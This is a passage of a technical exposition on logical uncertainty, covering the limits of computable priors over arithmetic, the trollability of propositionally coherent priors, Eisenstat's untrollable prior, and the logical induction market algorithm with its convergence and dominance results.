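A similar argument shows that no approximable, coherent prior that accepts PA can give every true Π1 sentence probability 1. Suppose one did. We use its estimates to keep a running verdict on each sentence. The verdict changes to "true" when the estimate rises above 0.6 and to "false" when it falls below 0.4, and otherwise stays the same. Because the prior is approximable, its estimates for each sentence converge, so each verdict changes only finitely many times.

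Now let V be the sentence "the verdict on V is 'false' at infinitely many stages". The verdict on V has to settle one way or the other:

- If it settles on "false" after stage n, then "the verdict on V is 'false' at every stage after n" is a true Π1 sentence and has probability 1. It implies V, so V also has probability 1, and the verdict must change to "true".
- If it settles on "true" after stage n, then "the verdict on V is 'true' at every stage after n" is a true Π1 sentence and has probability 1. It contradicts V, so V has probability 0, and the verdict must change to "false".

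Both cases are contradictory, so no such prior exists. Every approximable, coherent prior that accepts PA must give some true Π1 sentence a probability below 1, so the random-theory prior's failure to become certain of some true laws is not due to the way it draws sentences. Estimates can meet the requirement for Π1 sentences only if they keep changing forever on some other sentence, or if their limits are not coherent.

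One way to give up coherence is to draw only Π1 sentences. PA refutes every false Π1 sentence, so the process discards them all and eventually keeps every true one. If a sentence's probability is the chance that the resulting theory proves it, every true Π1 sentence has probability 1. But the theory leaves some more complicated sentences undecided, so these sentences and their negations all have probability 0.

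Assigning zero to both an undecided sentence and its negation can be defended, because the betting argument for making P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 assumes that someone will eventually settle the bet. A ticket that pays a dollar if the twin prime conjecture is true and another that pays a dollar if it is false may both remain unpaid forever, so a reasoner can value the pair at less than a dollar. But we wanted graded probabilities for undecided sentences, and this process gives only zeros.

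Mercier and colleagues suggest another way to weaken coherence. A reasoner would not have to give every theorem of PA probability 1 at the outset, but would have to give B probability 1 after conditioning on both A and "A implies B". A reasoner who had learned these two sentences could then always conclude B, but could still be uncertain about theorems whose proofs they had not seen. Such a prior might have to give some probability to inconsistent sets of sentences, which Mercier and colleagues call "impossible worlds". They leave open how to define a computable prior that learns logic in this way.

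## Can the order in which proofs arrive mislead a computable prior?

A weaker form of coherence requires a prior to respect only propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Propositional logic treats any sentence not built from these, such as "for all n, n = n", as having no inner structure. A prior that meets this weaker requirement can be computable because it can leave theorems of PA uncertain.

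In the simplest example, a fair coin flip decides the truth value of each unit. The probability of a sentence is the share of rows in its truth table that make it true. "For all n, n = n" and "for all m, m = m" each get probability 1/2, independently, although they express the same thing. The prior is non-dogmatic, and we can condition it on theorems as people prove them.

### Lowering a belief with true statements

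Suppose a speaker wants to lower our confidence in a sentence A, but says only true things. The speaker picks a theorem B that we have not recognised as one and tells us that A implies B, which is true because B is a theorem. This rules out the cases in which A is true and B is false, and leaves every case in which A is false. Under the coin-flip prior, A loses half its weight, and its odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2. Repeating this with four more theorems lowers the odds to 1:32, a probability of about 0.03. We have learned nothing that counts against A, because not-A also implies each of these theorems, a fact the speaker left out.

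In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski gives a proof, credited mainly to Garrabrant, that no computable prior recognises enough theorems to avoid this. Let P be a computable, non-dogmatic prior that respects propositional logic, and let A be a sentence to which P assigns a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof starts by showing that some theorem B has P(B given A) ≤ 1/2. If every theorem had a conditional probability above 1/2, every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate theorems from refutable sentences by comparing these probabilities with 1/2, but no program can do this because the two sets are recursively inseparable.

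If we can compute P only to within a chosen margin, the same argument gives a theorem B with conditional probability below 0.51. Repeating the argument with "A and B" in place of A gives another theorem C. The conditional probability of "B and C" is then at most 0.51 × 0.51, or about 0.26.

Now we condition on "A implies B". The two sides of the odds become

P(A and "A implies B") = P(A and B) ≤ P(A)/2,

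P(not A and "A implies B") = P(not A).

The weight of A falls by at least half and the weight of "not A" stays the same, so the odds of A fall by at least half. The updated prior is still computable and non-dogmatic, so the speaker can find another suitable theorem and repeat the step.

If A starts at a probability of 0.8, its odds are 4:1. Halving the odds five times gives 2:1, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 and 1:8, which correspond to probabilities of 0.67, 0.50, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.11. Each update at least halves the odds, so after five updates A's probability is 0.11 or lower.

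The value 1/2 affects only the speed. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a hand-drawn 2018 presentation of these results, worked out a case in which "A and B" has probability 0.5, "A and not B" has 0.3, and "not A" has 0.2. Learning that A implies B still lowers the probability of A from 0.8 to 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71.

Mathematicians sometimes make similar updates for good reasons. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, which says that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces that can be reassembled into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this incredible may come to doubt the axiom. In the speaker's examples, however, the implausible consequence is a theorem of PA, so it follows whether or not A is true.

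### Raising it again

To raise the probability of A, the speaker uses the same method on "not A". Some theorem B has P(B given not A) ≤ 1/2, so learning "not A implies B" at least halves the odds of "not A" and at least doubles the odds of A. Ten such updates raise odds of 1:8 to at least 128:1, a probability above 0.99. The speaker can then lower the probability of A again, and if PA leaves A undecided, can keep raising and lowering it forever. The post calls this weakness trollability.

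A proof eventually settles any sentence that PA decides, but the speaker can mislead us until then. Let D again be "the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 7". Ten updates raise the probability of D from 1/10 to above 0.99, whatever the digit is, and nobody can compute the digit to correct us.

The effect arises because the speaker can choose from infinitely many theorems and always put off the ones that would restore the balance. Conditioning does not cause it, because after any finite set of theorems, our probabilities are the same whatever order we heard them in.

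*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) defines the speaker's task, for probability in general, as deciding whether some subset of a given set of facts raises a listener's belief in a chosen claim to a given threshold. In most settings the answer depends on the facts, but here the manipulation theorem implies that it is yes for every undecided sentence and every threshold below 1.

### Predicting the speaker does not help

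So far, the speaker has had to search for theorems that we consider improbable. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* (2016) argues that simply going through all the theorems is enough. The post works with a different kind of prior, but the argument is shorter for ours. Let B1, B2, B3 and so on be a computable list of the theorems of PA, and let the speaker tell us that A implies B1, that A implies B2, and so on. After n statements,

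odds of A = P(A and B1 and ... and Bn) / P(not A).

As n grows, the numerator tends to the probability that A and all the theorems of PA are true. This limit is 0 because no computable measure puts positive weight on the completions of PA, so the probability of A falls towards 0.

A short program can produce these statements, but knowing exactly which program the speaker is running doesn't protect us. Each statement multiplies the odds of A by the probability we gave the new theorem, assuming A and the theorems before it. To keep the odds from falling to 0, we would have to predict the theorems so confidently that their joint probability stayed above some fixed positive number, and no computable prior can do that, however much computing power it uses.

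If we had already proved each theorem before hearing it, the speaker couldn't mislead us, because we would have nothing left to update on. But the order of our own proof search could then mislead us in the same way. Demski is mainly concerned with this internal version, in which the speaker only represents a bad order of proofs.

Conditioning on "B is provable" instead of B does not help either. Demski proved a similar theorem for priors that respect a logic of provability called GLS, in which whatever is provable is true. Demski concluded in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016) that this approach gives up nearly every other property we want from updates on proofs.

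### Being told something and its being true

Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the trouble comes from ignoring the source of the information. If another person picks which balls we see from a ball pit, we can learn little about the pit from the balls' colours unless we know how that person picks.

Statisticians have studied this problem with simpler evidence. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example with a fair die. You roll it and truthfully tell me either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. If the result is 3 or 4, you choose between the two statements at random. When you tell me {1, 2, 3, 4}, ordinary conditioning on that set gives 3 a probability of 1/4. But you make this statement with probability 1/2, and the probability that you roll a 3 and then make it is 1/12, so the correct probability is 1/6.

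*Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) examines when we can ignore this difference. Conditioning on the content of a statement is correct if we are equally likely to hear it under every possibility that it leaves open. With the die, this can't hold for both statements, however you choose between them. You always say {1, 2, 3, 4} after a 1 and always say {3, 4, 5, 6} after a 5, so after a 3 you would always have to say both. Grünwald and Halpern find that the condition rarely holds in general, and that the remedy is to condition on having received the statement.

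### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat applied this remedy to logic, and *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) presents the result. We draw sentences at random, as in Demski's process, giving each sentence a positive weight. But we now discard a sentence only if propositional logic shows that it contradicts the ones we have kept. Eisenstat interprets the sequence of kept sentences as what people will prove, in order. Before any proofs arrive, P(A) is the probability that A appears anywhere in the sequence.

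When the nth theorem arrives, we condition on its being sentence n in the sequence. After n theorems, the rest of the sequence is exactly what we would get by starting the process with those theorems as axioms. Conditioning on a theorem therefore has the same effect as adding it as an axiom, unlike in Demski's prior.

We can compute these probabilities to any accuracy. We can use a truth table to check whether a sentence contradicts the earlier ones, so we don't need an oracle. As in Demski's process, we almost certainly keep either A or "not A" within a known number of draws, so we also know how long to wait.

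If we conditioned on "A implies B" appearing somewhere in the sequence, the manipulation theorem would apply. Every sequence that makes A false would keep its weight, because it also makes "A implies B" true. When we condition on "A implies B" being the next sentence, most of those sequences lose their weight because they have a different sentence in that position.

### Why the speaker's influence is limited

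Let μ(A) be the drawing weight of A. As long as the statements so far don't contradict A in propositional logic, A could be the next sentence we draw, and the chance of this is at least μ(A). Discarding other sentences only makes A more likely to come up. The same is true of "not A", so the probability of an undecided sentence always satisfies

μ(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ 1 − μ(not A).

If both weights are 0.01, no series of true statements can move A below 0.01 or above 0.99.

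Suppose A and "not A" each have weight 1/100, and the speaker goes on forever with "A implies B1", "A implies B2" and so on. A is now false if we draw "not A", "not B1", "not B2" or any of the others before A. Let the "not B" sentences have weights of 1/200, 1/400, 1/800 and so on, which add up to 1/100, and suppose that no other sentence matters. A is true if we draw it before all of these sentences and "not A", which happens with probability (1/100)/(3/100) = 1/3. The speaker's statements therefore cannot lower the probability of A from 1/2 to less than 1/3. Under the coin-flip prior, the same statements would lower it to 0.

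A reader objected that the bounds are weak for most sentences. The drawing weights add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. For the rest, the bounds allow a speaker to make a few swings from below 0.01 to above 0.99, but a separate argument shows that the swings must eventually stop.

### Why the beliefs converge

Suppose the statements never settle A, and μ(A) is 0.001. We want to show that the probability of A eventually stays within a range of 0.01. The weights of all sentences have a finite sum, so we can choose a finite set F of sentences, including A, such that the sentences outside F have a total weight of at most 0.00001.

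From any stage onward, counting the draws we discard, the chance that a sentence outside F comes up before A is at most 0.00001/0.00101, which is less than 0.01. When A comes up, we either keep it or find that the sentences we already have rule it out. So with probability above 0.99, the process settles A using only the sentences we had at that stage and sentences in F.

If F has m sentences, there are at most 2^m ways to assign truth values to them. The speaker's statements can rule out some of these combinations but never restore one. After some stage N, they rule out no more combinations. From then on, a given series of draws from F has the same effect at every stage, so only draws from outside F can change the probability of A, and they change it by less than 0.01 in total. The same argument works for any smaller bound, so the probability converges.

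This also explains why the speaker's method fails. It needs infinitely many theorems, and all but finitely many of them concern sentences outside F. A surprising new connection between A and such a sentence hardly changes the probability of A, because we almost certainly settle A before we draw the other sentence.

The proofs require every weight to be positive and the total to be finite, but the weights don't have to depend on length. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, assigned to sentences in any computable order, would also work. Length-based weights determine which beliefs are hardest to change. A short sentence has tighter bounds, and statements about much longer sentences have little effect on it.

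### What the beliefs converge to

The combinations of truth values that survive in F depend on which statements the speaker eventually makes, but not on their order. If two speakers make the same infinite set of statements in different orders, both will eventually have ruled out everything in F that they will ever rule out. From then on, their listeners' probabilities for A differ by less than 0.01. The same holds for any smaller margin, so the limits are equal.

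A speaker can still affect the limit by never stating certain theorems. In the example with B1, B2 and so on, the probability of A may stay below 1/2 if the speaker never states the theorems themselves.

If someone eventually states every theorem of PA, the limit is fully coherent. Each theorem has probability 1 once we hear it, and each refutable sentence has probability 0 once we hear its negation. If PA proves that A implies B, we eventually hear this, and from then on P(A) ≤ P(B). The sum rule holds at every stage because it follows from propositional logic. The limit is also non-dogmatic, since the probability of a sentence that PA does not refute never falls below the sentence's drawing weight.

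The limit is Demski's random-theory prior with PA as its starting axioms. Once we have every theorem, a sentence contradicts the theorems and the sentences we have kept in propositional logic exactly when it contradicts PA together with those kept sentences, which is Demski's test. Eisenstat's method therefore uses computable stages, linked by ordinary conditioning, to reach a coherent prior that no program can compute. We can't compute the limit because we can't tell at which stage N the speaker has ruled out the last combination in F.

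### Slow calculations and poor early beliefs

The calculations are extremely slow. If a sentence and its negation each have a drawing weight of 2^−50, a single run may need about 2^50 draws, or a million billion, to settle the sentence. Each draw requires a consistency check, and a truth table for 300 units has 2^300 rows. Grünwald and Halpern describe the same difficulty for a computer that receives statements about which of 100 people are ill. It cannot list all 2^100 possibilities. It might store the statements instead, but checking whether a possibility is consistent with them can also be hard.

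*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* adds that full propositional consistency rules out doubts that people have. Someone who sees a complicated formula made of "and", "or" and "not" may not know whether any assignment of truth values satisfies it. If none does, Eisenstat's prior gives the formula probability 0 from the start.

The prior's early beliefs are crude outside propositional logic. At first, it treats the ten possible values of a digit of π as ten unrelated claims. Even with a grammar that treats the claims alike, each gets probability 1/10 only after someone states that exactly one of them is true.

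The prior learns little from frequencies. Suppose we hear the first million outputs of a slow computation, and 90% of them are 1s. Conditioning on these results has the same effect as adding them as axioms and leaves the drawing weights unchanged. If the weights are the same for a 1 and a 0 as the next output, a 1 still has probability 1/2. The fixed weights limit a speaker's influence, but they also keep the prior from learning from a representative sample.

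### Learning which rules the statements follow

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* tries to fix this by replacing the programs that print sentences in Demski's modified prior with randomly drawn programs that act as rules. Each of these reads a finite series of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a time limit. The limit is meant to keep the probabilities computable. A program joins the pool of rules only if it accepts everything stated so far.

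To extend the sequence, we draw a sentence S and run each rule to see whether it accepts S, "not S" or both. We remove rules that accept neither or run out of time. If some rules accept only S and others accept only "not S", we choose one of these two groups at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and remove the other. As we condition on true statements, rules that keep making mistakes should drop out, while correct ones keep their weight.

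The post offers no full proofs. An update to it notes that a rule that has been right about every statement so far can reach a point where it rejects both S and "not S". The rule then drops out, so a reasoner with this prior may expect a correct rule to stop applying at some point. The update suggests letting the process stop at such points and rescaling the probabilities, but leaves the problem open.

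The prior also has trouble representing a speaker's habits. Under Eisenstat's prior, someone who has heard a thousand statements chosen to discredit A still expects the next one to be an ordinary random draw. A better prior would allow that the speaker might avoid both A and "not A" for an astronomically long time. But Eisenstat's prior is computable only because one of the two is almost certain to come up within a known number of draws.

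## What does logical induction keep from algorithmic information theory?

Eisenstat's prior reaches a coherent limit through computable stages, but it learns little from frequencies during those stages. A better limit would not fix this, because every coherent limit that accepts PA gives probability 0 or 1 to each sentence PA decides. Two methods can therefore share a limit and still disagree about every sentence whose proof they have not yet found. Logical induction, an algorithm from 2016, deals with beliefs before proofs are found. Like Solomonoff's method, it runs all programs of a certain kind in competition, but its programs bet on sentences and need not predict them.

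### First digits nobody can compute

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) poses the problem with enormous powers of 3. In arrow notation, 3↑3 is 3^3 = 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3) = 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many 3s, and probably nobody will ever learn its first digit.

The first digits of powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, so the digit d comes first with frequency log10(1 + 1/d), which is about 0.301 for 1. Someone who must quickly estimate the probability that 3↑↑↑3 starts with 1 should therefore say about 0.301. Neither coherence in the limit nor uniform coherence requires an approximation to give this figure.

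The Benford test takes the sentences "the first digit of 3↑...↑3, with n arrows, is 1" and requires a time-limited program's answers to tend to log10 2 as n grows. A program can pass by printing 0.301 every time, so Garrabrant and colleagues also define a general test. They call a sequence of sentences an irreducible pattern with probability p if no fast program can pick out a subsequence in which the frequency of truths stays away from p. For the first m sentences picked out by a program of K bits, the frequency may differ from p by at most a constant times

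K × √(log log m) / √m.

Longer programs get a larger allowance because there are more of them, and some will find an unusual subsequence by luck. The first digits in the test plausibly form such a pattern, but this is an assumption.

The learning algorithm looks for a reference class, a set of similar sentences that a short program can recognise. For each candidate probability, it goes through every short program that might pick out an unusual subsequence, and chooses the best reference class it can find for each one. A class scores badly if its program is long or if the frequency among the settled cases in the subsequence is far from the candidate probability. A gap of 0.05 counts almost 90 times as much over 100 million settled cases as over 10,000. The algorithm outputs the candidate with the best worst-case score, and it provably passes the general test.

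However, its probabilities are not guaranteed to become coherent in the limit. The program-drawing version of Demski's prior handles logical relations but has no guarantee about frequencies. MIRI's *New paper* reports that simple algorithms for handling logical relations and for matching frequencies seemed quite incompatible, and that logical induction came out of Garrabrant's attempts to do both at once.

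### Charging programs for their running time

Another approach is to keep the universal prior but penalise slow programs, as Schmidhuber's speed prior does. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes the speed prior as more practical than Solomonoff's prior. In cousin_it's simplified form, a program's penalty is its length plus the logarithm of its running time, so a program of L bits that runs for t steps has a weight of 2^−L / t.

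The speed prior delays the point at which Wei Dai's program, which searches all proofs of up to 10^100 symbols, outweighs a coin-flipping program. Under M, that happens after about 10,000 theorems. Searching those proofs takes at least 2^(10^100) steps, so under the speed prior the program would need about 10^100 theorems.

In a comment on the same post, Charlie Steiner pointed out the opposite danger, that if only speed counts, the best program is a lookup table of the known answers. A table of N answers takes about N bits and N steps, so its length plus log time is about N + log N. A search program stays short as N grows, but no computable function bounds the time it needs to settle all the decidable sentences among the first N. For large enough N, even the logarithm of that time exceeds N. For example, a table of 20,000 answers has a total of about 20,014, while a 10,000-bit search that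 runs for 2^15,000 steps has a total of 25,000. The table has the lower total, but it contains no information about the next sentence. cousin_it thought that length plus log time might still be a reasonable compromise, and neither had a proof.

In the 2015 series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant tried a time-limited version of Solomonoff's mixture and found that it fails the Benford test. A later post gives an example in which the right probability for certain bits is 1/3, but the mixture eventually gives more weight to programs that copy or negate one of their earlier answers and so output 4/9 or 5/9. Programs that output 1/3 lose all their weight relative to these. The earlier answers should have no effect on the later ones, because they were guesses made before the relevant computation had finished.

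### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices. On each day n, a slow process publishes a finite list of theorems, such as all those that PA proves in at most n characters. A share in a sentence S is worth one dollar if S is true and nothing if S is false. P_n(S) is the share's price on day n, and anyone may buy or sell at that price.

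A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy for each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy is a formula for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given all prices up to and including that day's. The formula must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price cannot cause a jump in the number of shares traded.

We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that propositional logic allows, given the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

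Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day gains 50 cents a day once the theorem is published, so it exploits the market. Traders can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but decides neither A nor B, and a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, for a total of five dollars. Once "A or B" is published, the shares are worth at least ten dollars under every truth assignment that remains possible.

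Logical induction uses a weaker form of the betting argument for coherence. A bookie who has computed one digit of π can still win some money from a logical inductor, but no efficient strategy can win without limit while risking only a fixed amount. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) compares this result to the efficient market hypothesis in economics.

### Finding the prices

The algorithm works in four steps:

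- List the traders. We pair every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that exceeds its limit on some day makes no trade that day.
- Limit their losses. For each trader and each whole number b, we make a copy whose trades are scaled down so that it can never lose more than b dollars under any assignment still allowed.
- Combine the copies. We add up all their trades, giving the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 2^−(k+b). Trader k joins on day k, so each day's sum is a finite computation.
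- Choose the day's prices so that the combined trade gains at most 2^−n dollars under any assignment.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. Suppose we raise the price of each sentence that the combined order buys and lower the price of each one it sells, keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Because the strategies are continuous, this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined order buys only at a dollar and sells only at zero, so it cannot gain. A program can find fractions close enough to these prices by trying all possibilities.

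For example, suppose that at price p one trader orders 0.3 − p shares of S, with weight 1/4, and another orders 0.9 − p shares, with weight 1/8. Their weighted orders cancel at a price of 0.5.

Continuity matters for sentences such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or more would trade at every price. With continuous strategies, there is a price very close to 50 cents at which trading stops.

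The combined trades gain less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar in total. The budgets and weights also ensure that the copies together can never lose more than two dollars. If one copy gained G dollars, the combined trades would gain at least G × 2^−(k+b) − 2, so

G < 3 × 2^(k+b).

The copy of trader 10 with a budget of five dollars therefore never gains more than 98,304 dollars. Every efficient trader is on the list, so none can exploit the market.

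### How the prices learn frequencies

Suppose the first-digit sentences are true 30.1% of the time, with no pattern that an efficient program can detect, but the price of the nth sentence on day n keeps returning to 20 cents. A trader can buy a share at 20 cents, wait until someone settles the sentence, and then buy again at the next low price. About 30% of its shares pay a dollar, so it gains about ten cents per share on average. It never holds more than one unsettled share, so its risk is limited. Its gains would grow without limit, so the price cannot keep returning to 20 cents.

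The general theorem applies to sentences S_1, S_2, ... that a program can write down quickly and that the theory decides. If the frequency of true sentences is p in every subsequence that an efficient rule can pick out, even a rule that uses the market's prices, then P_n(S_n) tends to p. For example, if the 10^(10^n)th digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price on day n of "the 10^(10^n)th digit of π is 7" tends to 1/10. Similarly, if outputs are 1 nine times in ten with no detectable pattern, the price of "the output is 1" approaches 0.9, whereas Demski could not prove that the random-theory prior reaches 0.9.

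Every logical inductor is also uniformly coherent. If PA proves that exactly one of A_n, B_n and C_n is true for each n, and their prices keep adding up to $1.10, a trader can sell one share of each and make ten cents whichever is true.

### Traders without a theory of mathematics

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm a Solomonoff-style approach to logical uncertainty. Like Solomonoff induction, it lists all programs of some kind, gives each a positive weight, and guarantees a bound relative to each one. The total loss of Solomonoff's prior M is at most L bits on any sequence that an L-bit program generates. In logical induction, the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

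The preference for short programs matters less. The weights 2^−(k+b) depend on a trader's position in the list, and the list can be in any computable order. If we list programs by length, a 1,000-bit trader may come at about position 2^1,000, so its weight is far below the 2^−1,000 that the universal prior would give it.

A larger change is that a trader doesn't have to predict anything. A program in Solomonoff's mixture has to predict every bit, and its weight depends on its whole record. No program can do this correctly for mathematics, since none lists a completion of PA. A trader can specialise in a single pattern. If S costs 40 cents and "not not S" costs 55 cents, it can buy the first, sell the second and make 15 cents whether or not S is true.

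Logical induction also gives up conditioning as its rule for updating beliefs. When a new theorem B arrives, the algorithm recalculates the prices, and the new price of A need not equal the old price of "A and B" divided by the old price of B. The manipulation theorem for priors that update by conditioning therefore does not apply. If the price of A kept moving from below 30 cents to above 70 cents and back, a trader could buy one share low, sell it high, and make at least 40 cents each time. So the price of every sentence must converge, in whatever order the theorems arrive.

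We can still use conditional probabilities to add axioms. If we divide the price of "A and B" by the price of B each day, capping the result at 1, we get a logical inductor for the theory with B added. The cap is necessary because early prices can be badly incoherent. For example, "A and B" might be priced at 12 cents and B at one cent.

### The even bits

In the comments on cousin_it's post, Garrabrant gave an example of what a mixture can get wrong. Every even bit of a sequence is 1, and the odd bits follow no computable rule. Under hypothesis G, the even bits are 1 and the odd bits are coin flips. We now add an uncomputable hypothesis H that gets every odd bit right but sometimes gives the next even bit a 90% chance of being 0.

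Each odd bit doubles the odds of H against G, and each bad prediction divides them by ten. Suppose H starts at odds of 1 to 1,000. After 20 odd bits its odds are about 1,050 to 1, and if it then makes a bad prediction, the mixture gives the true bit a probability of about 0.1. The odds fall to about 105 to 1, but four more odd bits raise them to about 1,680 to 1, and H can make another bad prediction. The mixture can therefore be badly wrong about every fourth even bit forever, even though the pattern is very simple.

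In a market, a trader that buys "the next even bit is 1" whenever it is cheap would profit from each of these mistakes. A trader based on H could profit from the odd bits only until their prices matched H's predictions, and would then have no new gains to cover its losses on the even bits. In the mixture, by contrast, H keeps gaining weight relative to G because G never improves on the odd bits.

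cousin_it replied that this is a complaint against Bayesian reasoning in general, not just Solomonoff's version. Garrabrant agreed, but limited the complaint to cases where the prior gives the truth probability zero, as both G and H do here. The example also needs the extra hypothesis. Without it, the rescaled M does learn the even bits, by the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues. Garrabrant's point was that this success depends on which hypotheses are in the mixture, whereas a market learns the pattern even after we add uncomputable traders. This matters for mathematics because M gives the completions of PA a total weight of zero.

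### Dominating the universal semimeasure

Logical inductors can also predict ordinary bit sequences. We add new symbols b_1, b_2, b_3 and so on to the language, each standing for a statement that no axiom mentions. For a string x of n bits, let P∞(x) be the limiting price of the sentence saying that b_1 to b_n have exactly the truth values in x. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every logical inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that

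P∞(x) ≥ C × M(x), for every finite string x.

The proof uses traders that compare prices with rising estimates of M. If M(x) is 2^−20 and the price of x is 2^−30, one dollar buys 2^30 shares, which are worth 1,024 dollars on average under M. An average can't exceed the highest value, so some sequence of bits makes a trader's holdings worth at least the average, and no axiom rules that sequence out. If P∞ did not dominate M, traders could find ever larger ratios of M(x) to the price of x, and a combination of these traders would exploit the market.

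M does not dominate P∞. P∞ gives positive probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. In one such theory, b_k is true if program k outputs 1 and false if it outputs 0. P∞ therefore gives positive probability to the set of sequences that satisfy this theory, but M gives that set probability zero, for the same reason that it gives zero to completions of PA.

The theorem that logical inductors dominate the universal semimeasure M is only about the limit, though MIRI's brief summary states it without that restriction. On any given day, the algorithm gives nonzero prices to only finitely many sentences, so its prices on that day cannot dominate M.

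Complexity also enters through a bound on how extreme the limiting prices can be. Let κ(S) be the length of the shortest initial stretch of input that makes a universal machine output S. This is at most K(S), up to a constant. For some constant C > 0,

P∞(S) ≥ C × 2^−κ(S) if the theory does not refute S,

P∞(S) ≤ 1 − C × 2^−κ(S) if the theory does not prove S.

A simpler argument shows why the price of an unrefuted sentence cannot fall to zero. If it did, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would spend at most a dollar in total and own ever more shares, each worth a dollar if the sentence is true.

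These bounds hold for every logical inductor, whatever weights its traders have. They also mean that the limiting price of PA's consistency sentence is below 1 if PA is consistent. The random-theory prior also has similar lower bounds and a coherent limit, so the main advantage of logical induction is its behavior before the limit.

### How long the learning takes

The guarantees before the limit are asymptotic too. If we set every price to zero for the first 10^100 days of a logical inductor, it remains a logical inductor, because the criterion doesn't depend on any finite number of days. The Benford test has the same weakness. People have computed the first digits of only two of its numbers, 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, and will probably never learn another. A trader that waits for these sentences to be settled would have almost no data. Another trader might extend the pattern from ordinary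 powers of 3, but no theorem establishes how soon the prices would reflect this.

The bound on a trader's gains is also too weak to help in practice. The copy of trader 1,000 with a budget of one dollar may gain almost 3 × 2^1,001 dollars before the bound rules out further gains. A pattern that this trader detects could therefore stay mispriced for an extremely long time.

No better algorithm could provide a general computable rate of convergence because, as with Demski's prior, such a rate would let a program decide which sentences are theorems of PA. The price of a sentence that isn't a theorem has a limit below 1, so it would eventually be lower than the rate allows for a theorem at that stage.

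Each day's calculation is also extremely slow. To test a single set of prices, the basic method checks the combined trade against every truth assignment for the sentences involved, and it may have to test a vast number of sets. We cannot direct the algorithm towards one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use and compare it to Solomonoff's theory, which inspired practical methods that combine many predictors.

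*Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as one answer to the problem of unproved statements, and gives the example of a program estimating whether another program will cooperate with it. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also uses bets by limited traders, but applies them to a language model's probabilities for a finite set of statements. It measures incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit from trading at most one share in total. If a model gives A and "not A" each a probability of 0.6, selling half a share of each brings in 60 cents and pays out 50 cents later, a sure profit of 10 cents. We can calculate this figure without waiting for a limit, but only for logical relations that we already know.
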